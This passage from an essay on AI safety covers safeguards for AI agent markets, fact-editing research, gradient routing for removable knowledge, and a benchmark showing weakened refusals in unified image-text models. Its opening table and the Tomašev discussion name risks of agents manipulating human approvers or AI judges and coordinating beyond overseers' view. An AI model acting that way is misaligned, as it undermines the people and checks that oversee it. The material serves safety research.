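| Isolation | The market monitors every channel to the outside world, and people approve actions with real effects | A capable system could overwhelm people with requests or manipulate them |
| Payment for approved work | An AI judge decides whether the work met its terms before the agent gets paid | Other agents might manipulate the judge |
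| Charges for clutter | An agent pays more to add information that a shared database already contains | Duplicate information is sometimes useful |
| Safety certificates | Customers pay more for agents that have passed strict checks | It is hard to estimate costs and risks in advance |

The certificates are there because safety checks cost money and slow agents down, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) uses the patchwork idea in a plan for economies of AI agents but does not formally model this competition.

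Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents may be easier to govern than one general AI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align a hidden process of thought. Financial regulators similarly suspend trading without knowing what each trader is thinking. The argument is reasonable as long as agents have to use the market, but it hardly applies to agents that meet on the open internet, where no operator can impose the rules. Even overseers who can read every message may miss what a group is planning.

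The proposal is untested, and its layers of protection work well together only if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one model, which would help them cooperate. Being copies would also make their faults more alike, as with the three identical reviewers.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A developer can put firm boundaries between agents more easily than between the pieces of knowledge inside one network. Researchers have hoped that finding where a network stores a piece of knowledge would let them change or remove it there.

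In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model would normally continue with "Seattle". They added noise to its representation of "Space Needle" so that it lost the answer. Then they restored the original activity in one place at a time and checked whether "Seattle" came back. The model seemed to recall the fact in the places where restoring the activity had the strongest effect. By changing weights in the layers containing those places, they could make the model name another city.

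In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether this way of finding facts helped researchers choose where to edit them, and found that it hardly did. Researchers could often change a fact by editing layers where the tracing method had found little. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the tracing result for a particular fact barely improved predictions of whether an edit would work.

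Information passes through many layers of a network, so an edit in one layer can override what an earlier layer supplied. Similarly, someone can turn off a lamp at the switch or the fuse box, even though the light comes from neither. Editing did work in Hase and colleagues' study, so their finding does not show that looking inside networks is useless. But it does mean that researchers have to test a proposed repair directly, even when they have good evidence about where the relevant information is.

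### Knowledge in removable weights

Developers can also decide, before training starts, which part of a network will store certain knowledge. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this called gradient routing. In ordinary training, each example can change any of the network's weights, but in gradient routing the developer blocks some of these changes depending on the example's subject. Text about dangerous viruses, for instance, might change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

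Developers cannot label billions of documents perfectly, so leaving dangerous text out of the training data, though simpler, would miss some of it. Gradient routing might work better when documents are missed. Suppose that a network knows a dangerous fact when the strengths of two weights, one general and one removable, add up to 10. Training on correctly labelled documents raises the removable weight to 9. Unlabelled documents can change both weights, but only 1 unit is still missing, so each rises by 0.5. Deleting the removable weight then leaves 0.5 of the original 10. If the developer had discarded the labelled documents instead, training on enough unlabelled ones would have raised the general weight to 10.

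Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version of gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, and knowledge of one language from a model trained on two. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than leaving out the labelled text or using an earlier form of gradient routing. The removal was also fairly hard to reverse, as the biology model needed seven times as many steps of further training to recover the knowledge as a model in which a standard method had suppressed it after training.

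These models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the results may not hold at full scale. The side effects depend on the subject removed as well as the method. Medicine and biology overlap, for example, so a developer who removes one has to decide how much of the other she is willing to lose. A model without dangerous knowledge in its weights could still find some of it with a search tool.

Developers can also label documents about viruses much more easily than training examples that will make a model deceitful. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on bad advice about cars was enough to make a model broadly harmful, and few developers would have thought to send that advice to the removable weights.

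Gradient routing still supports part of the case for decomposition. Shilov and colleagues built a removable part into the network, then tested whether removing it had the intended effect. They did this without a theory of intelligence or a full explanation of the finished network.

### One network for words and pictures

Some developers are instead building single models to do tasks that separate models used to perform. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) describes the choice between unified and modular models as an open scientific question. Unified models can transfer what they learn from one kind of data to another, but Liang reports that they can be harder to interpret and control.

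*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the safety of models that can both interpret and generate images. Its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, contains 2,939 malicious requests across seven kinds of task, including writing text, answering questions about images and editing images. A response counted as safe only if it was harmless both by itself and in the context of the request.

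Requests for harmful text give the clearest comparison, because every model can answer them. All five models below build on versions of the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Abilities | Safe responses to malicious text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Text only | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text and interpreting images | 98.7% |
| Show-o2 | Text, interpreting and generating images | 89.4% |
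| Tar-7B | Text, interpreting, generating and editing images | 66.0% |
| Bagel | Text, interpreting, generating and editing images | 51.4% |

Peng and colleagues also looked at how the models would begin their answers to 630 of these requests. The original language model gave a 94% probability to words that typically start a refusal. Tar-7B gave them 17%, and Bagel gave them almost none. The additional training therefore weakened the tendency to refuse, even in tasks that did not involve images.

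This does not show that combining tasks always makes a model less safe. Chameleon, the only open unified model that Peng and colleagues mark as having had safety training, gave safe responses 99.3% of the time. It did so largely by refusing 83% of the requests, and it scored poorly on usefulness. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 gave safe responses 87% of the time across all seven tasks. GPT-4o reached 95% on the five tasks that Peng and colleagues could test, and was also highly useful. The weaker results may therefore come from retraining a model without repeating its safety training. Peng and colleagues themselves conclude only that current unification methods do not reliably preserve safety.

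One of the faults even seems to come from keeping parts separate. The open models never explicitly refused to generate an image, which Peng and colleagues attribute to a separate image-generation process that gives the models no easy way to refuse. A designer who divides a system has to make sure its safeguards cover every part.

The results concern how developers arrange and train a system, not whether intelligence has a unifying principle. Someone who believes that every mind minimises free energy could build an AI from a hundred separate modules that each do so. A single network could also handle words and pictures with thousands of unrelated skills, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. If Bagel answers a dangerous request that Qwen2.5 would have refused, the cause may be Bagel's training data, its design or a missing safeguard. Its developers could fix any of these without settling what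 intelligence is.
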